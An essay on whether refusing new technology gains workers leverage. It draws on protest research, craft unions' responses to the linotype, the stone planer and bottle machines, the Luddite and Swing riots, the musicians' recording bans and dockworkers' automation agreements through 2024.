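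Just Stop Oil's full record is also hard to judge. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) found that the group got far more press coverage than Friends of the Earth or Greenpeace, pushed politicians to talk about oil and gas licenses, and didn't turn the public against climate policy. But much of the coverage was about the disruption. The *Daily Mail*, Britain's highest-circulation paid newspaper, used the term "eco-zealots" in 32% of its articles mentioning the group. A court also sentenced five activists to four to five years in prison for planning the motorway protests. Just Stop Oil ended its disruptive campaign in 2025, saying it had won its demand on licenses. Berglund and colleagues consider the group's effects on support for the climate movement and on repression of protest ambiguous.

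All of these gains depend on a moderate group that can use them. The experiments presented participants with a moderate group that had a clear program, and in the climate experiment that group also lobbied governments and ran petitions. Friends of the Earth had existed in Britain for half a century when the motorway protests began. If the illustrators refuse the image generator and no guild or union has a proposal ready, a worried studio manager has nobody to call. Climate Matters' *Study of the month* also advises radical and moderate groups to stress shared grievances, so that the radicals bring attention and the moderates can build on it.

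A writer for Waging Nonviolence (2023) interviewed 12 Just Stop Oil members about how radical flanks work in practice and found that they had engaged with the research. The group had begun by occupying oil depots before it turned to throwing soup at paintings. But a group with a theory of the flank effect still can't control whether moderates use the opening it creates. Moderates may prefer to denounce the radicals, while opponents may work just as hard to tie the two together.

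### Turning objections into a norm

One objection to refusal is that others will go ahead anyway. If one architect refuses to design an execution chamber, for example, the state will hire another. The most direct answer is to get the others to refuse too.

In 2003 Raphael Sperry, the founder of Architects/Designers/Planners for Social Responsibility, began a campaign against designing prisons. Critics replied that conscientious architects would design better prisons, and that if they refused, people who cared less about human rights would take the work. In 2020, as Prospect reports, the American Institute of Architects forbade its members to design execution chambers or cells for prolonged solitary confinement. Architects who objected to such work could then cite a professional rule to a client or employer, rather than only a private scruple.

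The institute took 17 years to adopt a rule, and the rule was much narrower than Sperry's case against prisons implied. Architects can still design ordinary prisons, and membership of the institute is voluntary, so a state can hire a non-member. The rule also covered the two practices for which the harm-reduction argument was weakest. It is hard to argue that good design makes an execution chamber humane. It is much easier to argue that people can improve most uses of image generators or office AI by taking part.

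Norms of refusal also need people to regard refusal as a respectable choice. Shah, Stroupe and colleagues argue in *Refusing Educational Technology* that people in education mostly don't. Even sharp critics of classroom technology tend toward what the essay calls "critical optimism", the view that educators can steer a harmful tool toward good ends with the right guardrails. One university syllabus it quotes accuses AI companies of outright theft of labor, then encourages students to use their models. Shah and colleagues concede that generative AI's spread through society as a whole is "virtually impossible to stop", but they hope for a norm within schools of approaching unproven technologies with caution and a readiness to refuse, through decisions about curriculum, bureaucracy and administration.

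People may also say they support a norm without following it. *Coke, Pepsi or Mecca Cola?* analyzes a survey of 820 Algerian students after the 2004 scandal over American soldiers' abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq. Almost 60% said they boycotted US goods, but fewer did, judging by their preferences in soda, clothing and mobile phones. A profession with a code and a membership list can at least check who is complying, but the organizers of a loose public pledge not to use AI can't, and they may overestimate how many people are keeping it.

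### Refusing whether or not it works

Some people think refusal matters whether or not it gains influence. Sociologist Ruha Benjamin's idea of informed refusal starts from informed consent, the medical rule that researchers must explain a study before anyone joins it. On this view, consent means little if people are penalized for refusing, so institutions should treat refusal as legitimate and learn from it. The Feminist Data Manifest-No, a declaration by a group of feminist scholars, applies a similar idea to data and pairs its refusals of harmful practices with commitments to better ones.

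Paris (2026), in *People Have the Right to Refuse AI*, rejects the claim that AI is inevitable and calls saying no "another viable option" alongside cooperatives and worker control of technology. On this view, teachers who refuse a chatbot don't have to show that their refusal will change the chatbot market, just as a patient who declines to join a drug trial doesn't have to show that the trial will stop.

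This position has the advantage of not depending on forecasts, which both sides of the debate about influence get wrong, and it spares objectors from having to justify themselves by results. It fits the illustrators who valued having nothing to do with the generator at 30, and for whom no deal the studio would accept was worth signing.

This argument is harder to apply when refusal harms other people. If a patients' charity leaves a hospital's AI committee on principle, its staff keep a clear conscience, but the patients who would have benefited from its advice had no say in the decision. Prospect's account of the prison debate has the same difficulty. Refusing to make solitary cells less cruel may eventually help to shrink the prison system, but in the meantime prisoners are held in worse cells.

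Few of these writers leave consequences out of their arguments. Paris thinks AI's spread isn't inevitable if enough people don't take part, and calls refusal "the first step to action". Barabas describes it as "a beginning that starts with an end". These are claims about influence that could turn out to be wrong. The essayist Wendell Berry, whom Shah and colleagues quote, was more modest about his decision not to buy a computer. He said he only wanted to limit his involvement in harmful technology, because he didn't know how to end it entirely.

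## Printers, stonecutters and bottle makers facing new machines

The effects of refusal are easier to check in disputes that ended long ago. In *Chapters on Machinery and Labor*, Barnett (1926) studied how American craft unions responded to four machines between 1887 and 1924: the linotype, which set type; the planer, which cut building stone; and two generations of glass bottle-making machines. Some unions accepted the machine and bargained over it, others tried to keep it out, and in one case two unions took opposite courses toward the same machine. If leverage depends on the other side's alternatives, the results should depend mostly on whether employers could run the machines without the people who objected to them.

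### The linotype

In 1887 compositors still set type by hand, much as they had in the sixteenth century. A linotype operator used a keyboard to set 4,000 to 6,000 ems (a printers' unit for measuring type) an hour, while a hand compositor averaged no more than 1,000. By the end of 1903, factories in the United States and Canada had made 8,618 linotypes, and about 7,500 of them were in use in those two countries.

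Barnett calculated how many hand compositors these machines could replace. At four compositors per machine, the total is 30,000. Many offices ran their machines in shifts, with about three operators for every two machines, which raises the total to 45,000. Operators worked eight hours a day instead of ten, which lowers it to 36,000.

In 1888, when fewer than 100 linotypes were running, the International Typographical Union's convention passed a resolution in favor of recognizing typesetting machines, and urged local unions to get members hired to run them at hand compositors' pay. In 1889 it made a general rule that only practical printers could operate the machines. Two years later the Indianapolis local sent two members to New York to watch linotypes at work. After their report, the national convention replaced piece rates with time wages, because nobody yet knew what a normal day's output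 was. It also set a maximum of eight hours a day, because operators found the work more exhausting. The union dropped both as national rules in 1893 to give the locals more freedom, but most local contracts kept them.

The union also made the machines easier to adopt. Locals agreed to "learners' scales", lower wages during a short training period, and several large locals bought or rented linotypes for members to practise on. The union kept most apprentices off the machines so that displaced men could have the jobs. It advised hand compositors not to compete with the machine on price. Its president, William Prescott, warned that competing would mean pay cuts of 40 to 60 percent, and that they could earn a better living than that in almost any unskilled job.

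Printers still lost work. An 1895 count of 15 New York offices found 1,512 printers before the linotype and 968 after it, a fall of 36%. These offices had installed 293 machines, so each machine had displaced fewer than two printers, whereas Barnett's estimate of the machines' capacity implied nearly five. Many of the operators were the offices' own compositors, who were new to the keyboard and still slow. The worst years were 1894 to 1896, when the machines spread during a business depression. Older printers who couldn't reach the required speed moved to small towns or left the trade. Union locals in several cities limited members to five days' work a week so that others could have a share.

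After 1897, growing demand for print more than made up for the jobs lost to typesetting machines. Cheaper typesetting led publishers to compete by printing bigger newspapers, and book and commercial printers passed their savings on to customers, who ordered more. Compositors were lucky that demand grew in this way. If publishers had instead cut the price of the same newspaper and sold more copies, press operators would have gained work but compositors wouldn't have, because a page is set only once however many copies are printed.

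By 1904 union members held more than 92% of the machine jobs, according to the union's count. Operators earned somewhat more in eight hours than hand compositors had earned in ten when the linotype arrived. Samuel Gompers, president of the American Federation of Labor, put this success down to the union's strength.

Barnett thought the union's strength only partly explained why its printers got to run the linotype. Employers in several cities had tried unskilled operators and given up, and non-union offices hired printers too. A linotype cost about as much to keep whether it produced a lot or a little, so a fast and accurate operator was worth the extra wages. Even the eight-hour day met little opposition, because cheap typesetting let publishers afford more capacity in the last hours before going to press, when they needed it most. But the union controlled most of the larger newspaper offices,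 and some publishers probably gave its members the machine work because they feared a boycott.

### The stone planer

The stonecutters tried to keep out the planer, a machine that could smooth and shape soft building stone as fast as seven or eight cutters with hammers and chisels. Most contractors ran it with laborers they had trained on the job.

The Chicago local led the resistance. In an 1896 strike it won limits on the planers' hours and a promise to replace the laborers with stonecutters, but contractors responded to the shorter hours by installing more planers. In 1898 the local demanded four hand cutters for every planer and, after a ten-week strike, settled for two. It then refused to work in any yard that used planers, and on June 1, 1899 every planer in Chicago stopped, leaving over $100,000 worth of machinery idle. The ban lasted until a strike across the building trades the next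 year, when the employers organized a rival union. Their contract with that union allowed "no restriction of the use of machinery or tools".

The national union tried to stop planed stone from reaching cities that had no planers. Its rule, which lasted in various forms from 1900 to 1908, required branches near the quarries to turn down work. They didn't want to, and often finished the stone and then said they hadn't known where it was going. In cities where masons set the stone, they rarely refused planed blocks. In 1908 the branches voted 957 to 521 to drop the rule.

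Contractors formed a national association in 1904 and used it to organize rival unions in one city after another, and these unions accepted planers. The stonecutters ended the feud in 1913 by giving up most of their claims over machinery and shipping. Refusal worked for a while in St. Louis, where a strong council of building unions backed the stonecutters and no contractor installed a planer between 1900 and 1915.

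By 1915 the planer and other new tools had probably pushed half of the country's 20,000 to 25,000 stonecutters out of the trade. The price of Bedford limestone, the main stone that contractors planed, had fallen by about 40% in Chicago since the late 1880s. But builders were turning to concrete and terra cotta, so cheaper stone created no extra work.

The stonecutters who remained did better than one would expect from the union's defeat. Joining Barnett's two wage series gives a rise in hourly pay of about 29% between 1900 and 1914. Granite cutters, whose trade was most similar, gained 30%, and bricklayers gained 42%.

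Barnett thinks the stonecutters' union might have won its members the jobs of operating the planers, at least for a time, if it had concentrated on those jobs instead of fighting the machine. But there was at most one operator for every ten stonecutters, so this would have saved few jobs.

### Two bottle machines

Glass blowers faced two machines in quick succession. The first, the semi-automatic, spread from 1898 and made jars and wide-mouthed bottles. It needed one skilled worker to gather the molten glass and another to press it, and two unions claimed the work.

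The Flint Glass Workers' Union controlled the factory that first tried the machine on small jars, in 1891. It insisted on limiting each worker's output to about what hand blowers made. The limit meant the owner saved nothing on labor, so he stopped making the jars and licensed the machine to non-union firms. By 1895 the union's president had decided that members should run the machine after all, but very few got the chance until 1898.

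The Glass Bottle Blowers' Association accepted new machines and negotiated the terms of their use. In 1897 its president, Denis Hayes, told Ball Brothers, the largest maker of fruit jars, that the union would not interfere with the machines. He asked the firm to employ union labor and to give blowers preference if they could learn the work. Ball Brothers hired Flint workers first, then gave machine jobs to some ninety blowers in 1898. The union accepted the piece rate that non-union plants already paid, and blowers who moved to the machines probably earned about half their old pay. By 1905, with faster machines and a higher rate, they earned as much as hand blowers.

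The 250 machines in use that year could have displaced about 1,500 blowers, a quarter of the 1897 workforce. Almost none were displaced, because demand for bottles of every kind was growing quickly. The number of hand blowers rose from 6,000 to 9,000 over those eight years. Union membership among skilled bottle workers rose from 67% in 1896 to 88% in 1907.

This is the closest the book comes to a controlled comparison, because both unions faced the same machine in the same decade. The Flint workers' demand sent the machine to non-union factories, while the Blowers ended up controlling most of the jobs on it. But the Blowers had an advantage the Flint workers lacked, because most of the machines went into bottle factories, whose owners still needed hand blowers for other products and didn't want to quarrel with their union. The Flint workers understood this and trained blowers in their own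 factory in Summitville, Indiana, until it burned down in 1903.

The second machine, the Owens automatic, came into use from 1905 and took that advantage away. It drew glass from the furnace by suction and needed only someone to watch it. The Owens company put the labor cost of a gross of pint beer bottles at 10 cents, against $1.47 by hand. The Blowers didn't try to keep the machine out. They also didn't ask to run it, because it needed few attendants, and employers could hire them for 20 cents an hour when blowers earned about $7 a day.

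The union tried to spread and protect the remaining work. It pushed for three shifts instead of two, took in fewer apprentices, and welcomed improved semi-automatic machines, which at least employed skilled men. It also cut hand rates in 1909, 1912 and 1914 on bottles that the Owens machine could make, mainly because manufacturers would otherwise have abandoned national bargaining. The cuts hardly slowed the machine's spread. The number of blowers and semi-automatic operators fell from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924. A blower earned about $7 a day in both years, while most American wages more than doubled.

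The union did a little better with another kind of automatic feeder, which spread after 1917. By then laborers' wages had risen from between a quarter and a third of blowers' wages to about half, so firms were willing to pay slightly more for experienced men. A 1918 agreement gave union members first claim on the jobs at the firms that signed it. Roughly a third of the 2,000 semi-automatic operators employed in 1917 moved to the new equipment.

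### Why the outcomes differed

Barnett put the differences down mainly to things that the unions couldn't control.

| Machine | Hand workers matched by one operator | Skill needed to run it | Extra demand from lower prices | Union response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype | 4 | Most of a printer's skill | Large | Accepted on conditions |
| Stone planer | 8 | Some of a stonecutter's skill | None visible | Refused |
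| Semi-automatic bottle machine | 4 in later versions | Some glassworking skill | Small | One union resisted, one accepted |
| Owens automatic | 18 in later versions | Almost none | Small | Accepted, without seeking the machine jobs |

Earlier economists hoped that machines would spread slowly enough for workers to adjust. Barnett found that the linotype took about ten years to spread, the planer seven and the glass feeders five. He argued that a slow spread helps only if a trade stops recruiting and its members can move to branches the machine hasn't reached. Bottle manufacturers had a reason to keep recruiting, because they paid apprentices half the journeyman's rate for the same work. Barnett estimated that reforming apprenticeship earlier would have kept at least a thousand men out of a dwindling craft. Each time engineers adapted the Owens machine to another kind of bottle, another group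 of blowers lost their work.

Non-union competition limited what a union could ask for. In 1896 about a third of bottle blowers did not belong to a union, so the Blowers' union could hardly threaten Ball Brothers with a walkout. The stonecutters started with less of this competition, but their restrictions gave contractors a reason to create it. Refusing can therefore weaken a group's leverage if it drives the other side to find or train substitutes.

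Barnett thought that opposition might succeed for a time if the machine saved little money and the union fully controlled the other workers whose cooperation the employer needed. That could give the trade time to shrink by taking in fewer newcomers.

### Whether policy or circumstance decided

Barnett doubted that union policy explained much of the difference in jobs lost. Circumstances may also explain the policies. Dowrick and Spencer (1994), in *Union Attitudes to Labor-Saving Innovation*, model when a union gains from an innovation that makes each worker more productive.

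Suppose the innovation multiplies each worker's output by θ while the wage w stays the same. The firm now pays only w/θ for a given amount of work, so it wants more work done, but it needs fewer people to do it. Let L be the number of jobs, and let η be the percentage by which employment rises when wages fall by 1%. A small improvement then changes employment by

dL/dθ = (L/θ) × (η − 1).

Jobs increase if η is above 1 and decrease if it is below 1. If η is 0.4 and a tool makes each worker 1% more productive, the firm buys 0.4% more work, which takes about 0.6% fewer people. Most of the industry-wide estimates of η that Dowrick and Spencer cite are below 0.5.

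A union that bargains over wages may accept some job losses in return for higher pay, so the model predicts opposition to new technology mainly from unions that care a lot about jobs. In the model, a union's bargaining strength has no systematic link to its attitude. The model also predicts more opposition from an industry-wide union than from a single-firm union. A firm that modernizes takes business from its rivals, so its own workers may gain while workers at other firms lose, and an industry-wide union usually represents both groups.

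The model fits the stonecutters well. Planers moved work from the city branches to those near the quarries. The national union included both, and the branches that wanted restrictions usually outvoted the quarry branches. The model also fits the printers, whose trade grew as typesetting got cheaper, though they had accepted the linotype years before that growth.

The model fits the Blowers badly. Demand for bottles hardly responded to price, so the model predicts that they would oppose the semi-automatic machine. They accepted the machine partly because changing tastes were creating other bottle work. Hayes also didn't believe refusal could succeed, and said in 1905 that English workers had fought labor-saving inventions "always to their own disaster".

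The model also omits two things that mattered a great deal in these trades. It assumes that the same workers will use the new tool, but the Owens machine let manufacturers replace blowers with laborers. And it predicts what a union will want without accounting for whether the employer can adopt the tool against the union's wishes.

If the model is roughly right, unions refuse a machine mostly when they expect to lose jobs to it. In that case, the stonecutters refused partly because they expected heavy losses, and their refusal did not cause all the losses that followed. The printers' success is also weaker evidence for accepting machines than it looks, because publishers would have needed printers to run them under almost any union policy.

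Union policy probably had more effect on who got the remaining work and what it paid than on how many jobs survived. Barnett concluded that unions were much better at protecting the wages of members who kept their jobs than at saving jobs. Even on wages, accepting the machines was not clearly better than refusing them. The stonecutters refused and their wages nearly kept pace with those of granite cutters, while the Blowers cooperated and fell far behind other trades. Barnett thought this was because stone contractors had little invested in equipment and other building unions helped the stonecutters enforce their rates, whereas bottle manufacturers had expensive hand plants that would have become nearly worthless if rates had stayed up, so they would have broken with the union.

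### From the linotype to the computer

Printers at New York's newspapers kept control of typesetting for about 85 years after the 1889 rule. They lost it to phototypesetting, which forms letters photographically instead of casting them in metal, and to computers that could space lines and hyphenate words.

At first the national union relied on training, which had worked before. In 1962 it opened a training center in Colorado Springs, which it built and equipped with about $2 million of its own money, and by 1971 more than 2,000 printers had completed training there. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Improving Productivity* (1971) describes this as a continuation of the union's linotype policy of supplying employers with skilled operators to keep the work for its members. The union also loosened its rules on "bogus", the practice of paying printers to reset advertisements that had already run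 and then melt down the unused type. From 1969 it let locals trade bogus for pensions and other benefits.

Training could not restore the printers' old advantage, because newspapers could now teach typists much of the job. Publishers had wanted to manage without printers long before computers. Time's *The Press* describes how *The New York Times* hired 350 typists and other extra help in case of a strike and produced a trial edition of a few hundred copies without any printers.

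New York's local, known as Big Six, kept automation out for years in the campaign that Parker describes. The *Times* first aimed to computerize its typesetting in 1964. But in 1965, after a 114-day strike in 1962–63, the city's newspapers gave up their right to new automation in bargaining, according to *Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*.

The local's president, Bertram Powers, was willing to accept new machines for a high price. When the *New York Post* wanted a typesetting computer, he demanded half of the savings on wages, and the publisher gave up the machine, according to Time's *Unions*. The union for editorial staff was almost as worried as the publishers, because its members would also lose their jobs if papers closed. At the *World Journal Tribune*, Powers accepted the loss of 400 printers' jobs in return for eight weeks' severance pay instead of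 three, Time reported.

History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation* dates the decisive agreement to July 29, 1974. The printers let the newspapers automate typesetting, and the newspapers in effect guaranteed the jobs of 1,785 employees and full-time substitutes, 810 of them at the *Times*. The *Times* last set an issue by linotype in July 1978.

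The printers won this guarantee when they had become much easier to replace. Only two months earlier they had struck the *Daily News* and learned that it could print two million papers a day without them, as History of Information recounts. This gave the *Daily News* a much better fallback in the bargaining formula than any publisher had in the 1890s. But because of the 1965 concession, the printers still had a right they could sell. The guarantee would also cost the publishers less each year as printers retired. Dertouzos and Quinn (1985), in *Contractual responses to structural changes in labor markets*, similarly found that displaced workers at daily newspapers were likely to get some compensation for their jobs where long-term contractual relationships existed.

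The New York printers gained something from a decade of refusal because they ended it in exchange for a lifetime job guarantee while they still had bargaining power. In Dowrick and Spencer's model, insurance against unemployment makes a union more willing to accept new technology. This may help explain why members would agree to the deal, since a lifetime job guarantee is about the strongest such insurance a printer could have.

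The guarantee did nothing for people who might have entered the trade later. Freeman (2021), in *A Useful and Remunerative Job*, finds the same pattern among New York's printers, dockworkers, electricians, garment workers and metalworkers from the mid-1950s through the late 1960s. Their unions had some success protecting members' jobs, but less preserving blue-collar jobs for the next generation. According to CWA, the communications workers' union it then belonged to, a Detroit printers' local eventually reached a settlement for 130 compositors. The local had struck two newspapers in 1995 and faced a lockout from 1997.

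## Machine breakers, musicians and dockworkers

New York's newspaper printers could drop their refusal in exchange for a contract, but the English workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century rarely could, and the law banned their unions until 1824. American musicians in the 1940s and American dockworkers from 1960 onward had strong unions, and their main stoppages ended in signed agreements. These disputes give some idea of how much a contract adds to a stoppage and how long its terms last.

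### The Luddites

The Luddites were textile workers in the English Midlands and North who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, claiming to follow a mythical leader called Ned Ludd. Their demands differed by trade. The framework knitters of Nottinghamshire had used knitting frames for generations. They objected mainly that some hosiers, the merchants who employed them, paid below the customary rates and had untrained workers make cheap stockings from wide pieces of cloth. Knitters often broke those hosiers' frames and left others alone. The croppers of Yorkshire, who trimmed the surface of woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, wanted no shearing machines at all.

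In a 1952 essay, the historian Eric Hobsbawm described machine breaking as "collective bargaining by riot". The knitters lived in scattered villages and had no strike funds. If they stopped work, a hosier could give his frames to someone else. Breaking the frames made it harder for him to replace the knitters.

This reading fits the knitters, who wanted better terms, more than the croppers, who wanted the machines gone. The knitters also tried to get their terms into law. In 1812 the House of Commons passed a bill to regulate their trade, but the House of Lords rejected it. Some hosiers paid better rates for a while, though no law or contract obliged them to continue.

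The state meanwhile restored employers' ability to use machines without the workers' agreement. Parliament made frame breaking punishable by death in 1812, the government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. Mill owners kept buying machines, and the number of mechanical shears in Yorkshire rose from about 100 in 1806 to more than 1,400 in 1817, according to a count quoted by the historian E. P. Thompson. By then about a third of the croppers had no work.

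### The Swing riots

Farm laborers came closer to getting rid of a machine. Threshing by hand, which loosens grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a laborer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, and a water-driven one about ten times. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began breaking these machines, and the unrest spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 cases of arson, looting, machine breaking and attacks on the authorities. The rioters often used the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. They usually wanted higher wages as well as an end to the machines.

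*Rage against the Machines* (Caprettini and Voth, 2020) tests whether threshing machines caused the riots. Caprettini and Voth located machines using 549 newspaper advertisements and farm surveys, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of parishes without one. Winter unemployment was also higher where the machines had spread, at 7.6% against 5.5%.

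Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would distort this comparison, so Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil type. Early threshers were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with lighter soil therefore got more machines for reasons unrelated to their laborers' anger. These parishes had no more riots than others before 1830, but markedly more afterwards.

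By this method, each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, against about 0.4 in the simple comparison. The higher figure looks too large for parishes that averaged only 0.3 riots, probably because each machine in the data stands for several. The sources missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, and only 36 of those had advertised one.

The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in parishes near manufacturing towns, where laborers could leave for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which laborers had kept animals. In Hirschman's terms, people rioted more where they couldn't exit. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive, because the soil method was too weak to use with only half the parishes.

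These results concern why laborers rioted and don't measure what the riots won. In many parishes, farmers facing a crowd agreed to raise wages or put their machines away, and some magistrates urged them to. Lord Melbourne, the home secretary, then told magistrates to stop giving such advice. The army put down the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The government commuted most of these but hanged 19 people and transported nearly 500 to Australia. Once the soldiers arrived, farmers who had promised higher wages had little reason to keep paying them.

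The laborers seem to have had more effect on the machines. In their 1969 history *Captain Swing*, Hobsbawm and George Rudé concluded that threshing machines did not return on the old scale, and considered these rioters the most successful machine breakers of the century. In an earlier discussion paper, also titled *Rage Against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in areas where people had rioted. This finding deserves only limited weight because the published article does not repeat it.

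Farmers may also have had little to lose by giving up the machines. Parishes supported the unemployed out of local taxes, so a farmer who replaced laborers with a thresher still paid to support some of them. Caprettini and Voth mention an Oxfordshire farmer who had so many laborers that he had them dig with spades instead of ploughing. Barnett thought opposition could work for a time in a similar case, where the machine saves little money.

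Caprettini and Voth also credit the riots with starting a period of institutional reform. They cite research on the Great Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to more property holders but not to farm laborers.

### Musicians and the recording bans

Musicians had unusual leverage over recorded music because nobody could make a new record without them. Printers had protected themselves by running the linotype, but a jukebox needed no operator. By the 1940s, radio stations and jukebox companies were playing records in places where bands had once played. The American Federation of Musicians protested without success. Record companies could have done little to help, since, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they had no legal way to restrict how buyers used their records.

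In August 1942 the union's president, James Petrillo, forbade members to make any more recordings. The ban fell on record companies, although the businesses replacing live musicians were mostly radio stations and jukebox operators. Recording was the only stage that musicians could stop.

The companies had recorded as much as they could before the ban. During it, they could reissue old records or record singers with a vocal group instead of a band. The companies that most needed new recordings settled first. Decca, which depended on current popular songs, signed in September 1943. Capitol, which was only a year old and had hardly any back catalog, followed within weeks. Columbia and RCA Victor had plenty of older records to sell and held out until November 1944, when their rivals had been recording new music for a year. Petrillo had refused to end the ban even after the federal War Labor Board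 ordered the musicians back to work and President Franklin Roosevelt asked him to comply.

Under the agreements, the companies paid royalties on their sales into a fund that the union ran. The fund hired musicians to give free public performances and spent about $4.5 million on them between 1947 and 1949.

Congress then passed the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, a broad law restricting unions. It barred employers from paying into a fund that a union alone controlled. The royalties stopped at the end of that year, and Petrillo began a second ban on January 1, 1948. It ended with a settlement on December 14, 1948, in which the companies agreed to pay into a new, independently managed Music Performance Trust Fund. The union lost control of the money, but musicians got the work as before.

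Most of the benefit went to musicians who had given up nothing. The players who regularly made records lost their session fees during the bans, while the royalties funded free performances by other musicians, including some who didn't belong to the union. The recording musicians came to resent this, and some on the West Coast left the union. In 1964 the union negotiated a new settlement that moved half of the money for these performances to the people who played on the records.

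By the late 1960s the fund was hiring more than 300,000 musicians a year, a figure that probably counts bookings rather than different people. It allocated about $7.4 million in the 1970 fiscal year, or less than $25 a booking. That was extra pay, but it did not replace a regular job in a dance band or a radio orchestra.

The bans don't seem to have slowed recorded music for long. The fund's income depended on sales, and its allocations rose from $900,000 in fiscal 1950 to $7.4 million in fiscal 1970, even though the 1964 settlement halved its share. Some of the growth came from films and television, whose producers and distributors had agreed to similar payments in the 1950s. The musicians gained no control over whether people used recordings in place of bands, but they won a payment that grew as people used recordings more. The fund still pays for free concerts.

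### Mechanization on the West Coast docks

West Coast dockworkers agreed to mechanization in exchange for compensation before machines had taken many of their jobs. In the 1950s the International Longshoremen's and Warehousemen's Union (ILWU) enforced rules on gang size, the weight of each sling load and how often men handled the same cargo. Employers blamed these rules for the highest dock costs in the country. The union's leaders expected mechanization to reduce the work and decided to ask for something in return for accepting it.

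On October 18, 1960, the union signed the Mechanization and Modernization Agreement with the employers' group, the Pacific Maritime Association. Employers could bring in labor-saving equipment and drop many of the old rules, as long as they didn't speed up the work. In return, they paid $27.5 million over five and a half years. Fully registered longshoremen, known as "A" men, qualified for $7,920 on retirement in addition to their pensions. They would also get a guaranteed weekly wage if mechanization, but not a fall in trade, cut their work below 35 hours a week.

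The fund was fairly modest, at about $345 a year for each of the union's 14,490 registered members at the start of 1960. Partially registered "B" men and casual workers did not qualify for its benefits, and employers would cut their work first.

A second agreement in 1966 added $34.5 million and raised the retirement benefit to $13,000. The union itself asked to drop the wage guarantee because work had not declined, and it divided the unspent money among its members at $1,223 each. Employers got further cuts in gang sizes.

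Giving up the guarantee looked sensible in 1966 but much less so by 1971. Longshoremen worked 19.6 million hours in 1970, 17% fewer than in 1960, and registered membership had fallen by 15%. Some younger members called the deal an "old man's contract" because it paid people to retire and did little for those with decades left to work. It is unclear how much employers gained. The union thought employers were hiding some of the productivity increase, while employers thought the union was ignoring how much they had spent on equipment.

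The union's leaders also admitted that they had underestimated containers, the steel boxes that cranes lift whole from ships. Containers left much less work on the dock, and the remaining handwork was packing and unpacking them. When it signed the 1966 contract, the union had not foreseen that companies would set up depots just outside the docks, where members of another union did this work. A 1969 supplement promised the depot jobs to ILWU members.

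When the contract expired on July 1, 1971, members went on strike against their leaders' wishes and closed all 56 West Coast ports. President Richard Nixon used the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets a president seek a court order suspending a major strike for 80 days, and the ports reopened in October. The longshoremen walked out again in January 1972 and settled in February, after about 130 days on strike in all. They won higher pay and better medical and pension benefits, but the Nixon administration cut the pay rise nearly in half.

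The two agreements had kept labor peace for almost eleven years, and members who retired in that time benefited substantially. But the union could trade away its old work rules only once, and by 1971 it had few left to offer.

### Guarantees and royalties on the East Coast

The East Coast union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), gave up less and struck more often. In New York, nearly 40,000 men had once competed for about 17,000 dock jobs, and complicated rules had developed to share out the work. After a long stoppage in 1962–63, the government studied the port and recommended cutting gangs from 20 men to 17 in exchange for guaranteeing workers an income of at least 75% of their usual annual earnings.

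The two sides settled in February 1965, after the government had used the Taft-Hartley Act there too. Gangs shrank to 17 men by October 1967. Every longshoreman who had worked at least 700 hours in the qualifying year was guaranteed 1,600 hours' pay a year. The union struck again in 1968, mainly over containers, and won an increase to 2,080 hours, or 40 hours a week all year. The West Coast union had traded away its own guarantee two years before that strike.

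New York's employers were partly paying to end a disorderly system of casual hiring, so their guarantee may not show what employers at other ports would have paid. The 700-hour rule also excluded the least regularly employed workers, much as the West Coast agreement had excluded the "B" men.

The ILA won a payment on the containers themselves. On November 16, 1960, less than a month after the West Coast agreement, an arbitration board ordered New York's shipping companies to pay for every container that non-members had packed or unpacked away from the pier. The rate ranged from 35 cents a ton on conventional ships to a dollar on ships that mainly carried containers. From October 1961, either side could ask for a different rate if containers turned out to eliminate more or fewer jobs than expected.

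This royalty has outlasted every other term in these disputes except the musicians' fund. The *Master Contract* that the ILA signed in March 2025 with the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), still includes it. The rate is still a dollar a ton, although prices have risen more than tenfold since 1960. The union has kept its income up by adding charges, starting with a second royalty in 1971 and a third in 1977. The combined charge rose from $5.10 to $5.45 a ton in 2018, according to Federal Maritime Commission filings, and the 2025 contract adds 15 cents. The money funds health insurance, holidays and yearly cash payments.

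Unlike the West Coast's lump sums, a payment per ton grows with traffic. But a fixed rate has to be renegotiated regularly to keep its value.

### The 2024 strike and the 2025 contract

The East Coast contract that expired in September 2024 already banned fully automated terminals and equipment, IHS Markit reported. It also ruled out semi-automated equipment "until both parties agree to workforce protections and staffing levels" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). The union therefore entered the dispute with considerable protection, and the dispute was mostly about cranes it had allowed earlier.

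These were rail-mounted gantry cranes, which stack containers in the yard. Some of their movements are automated, and longshore workers control the rest from an office. One person can run several cranes, according to the Journal of Commerce (2024). Maritime Professional's *US Port Labor Talks to Resume on Tuesday* reported that the union wanted to eliminate its past concessions on these cranes.

Employers answered that the cranes create work. In USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024), they described a terminal that could handle only 775,000 containers with traditional equipment but nearly doubled its volume with the cranes, with an equal increase in hours worked. If this is right, the cranes did for that terminal what cheaper typesetting did for printers. But some of the extra cargo may have come from other ports where ILA members work.

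On October 1, 2024, the ILA began its first coastwide strike since 1977. Fortune (2025) counted 45,000 strikers, while Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* counted 20,000. Their ports handled more than half of US ocean imports, so shippers had few ways around them. Business groups urged President Joe Biden to use the Taft-Hartley Act, but he declined. After three days the employers agreed to raise top pay by 62% over six years, from $39 to $63 an hour. Both sides put off the issue of automation until January 15, 2025.

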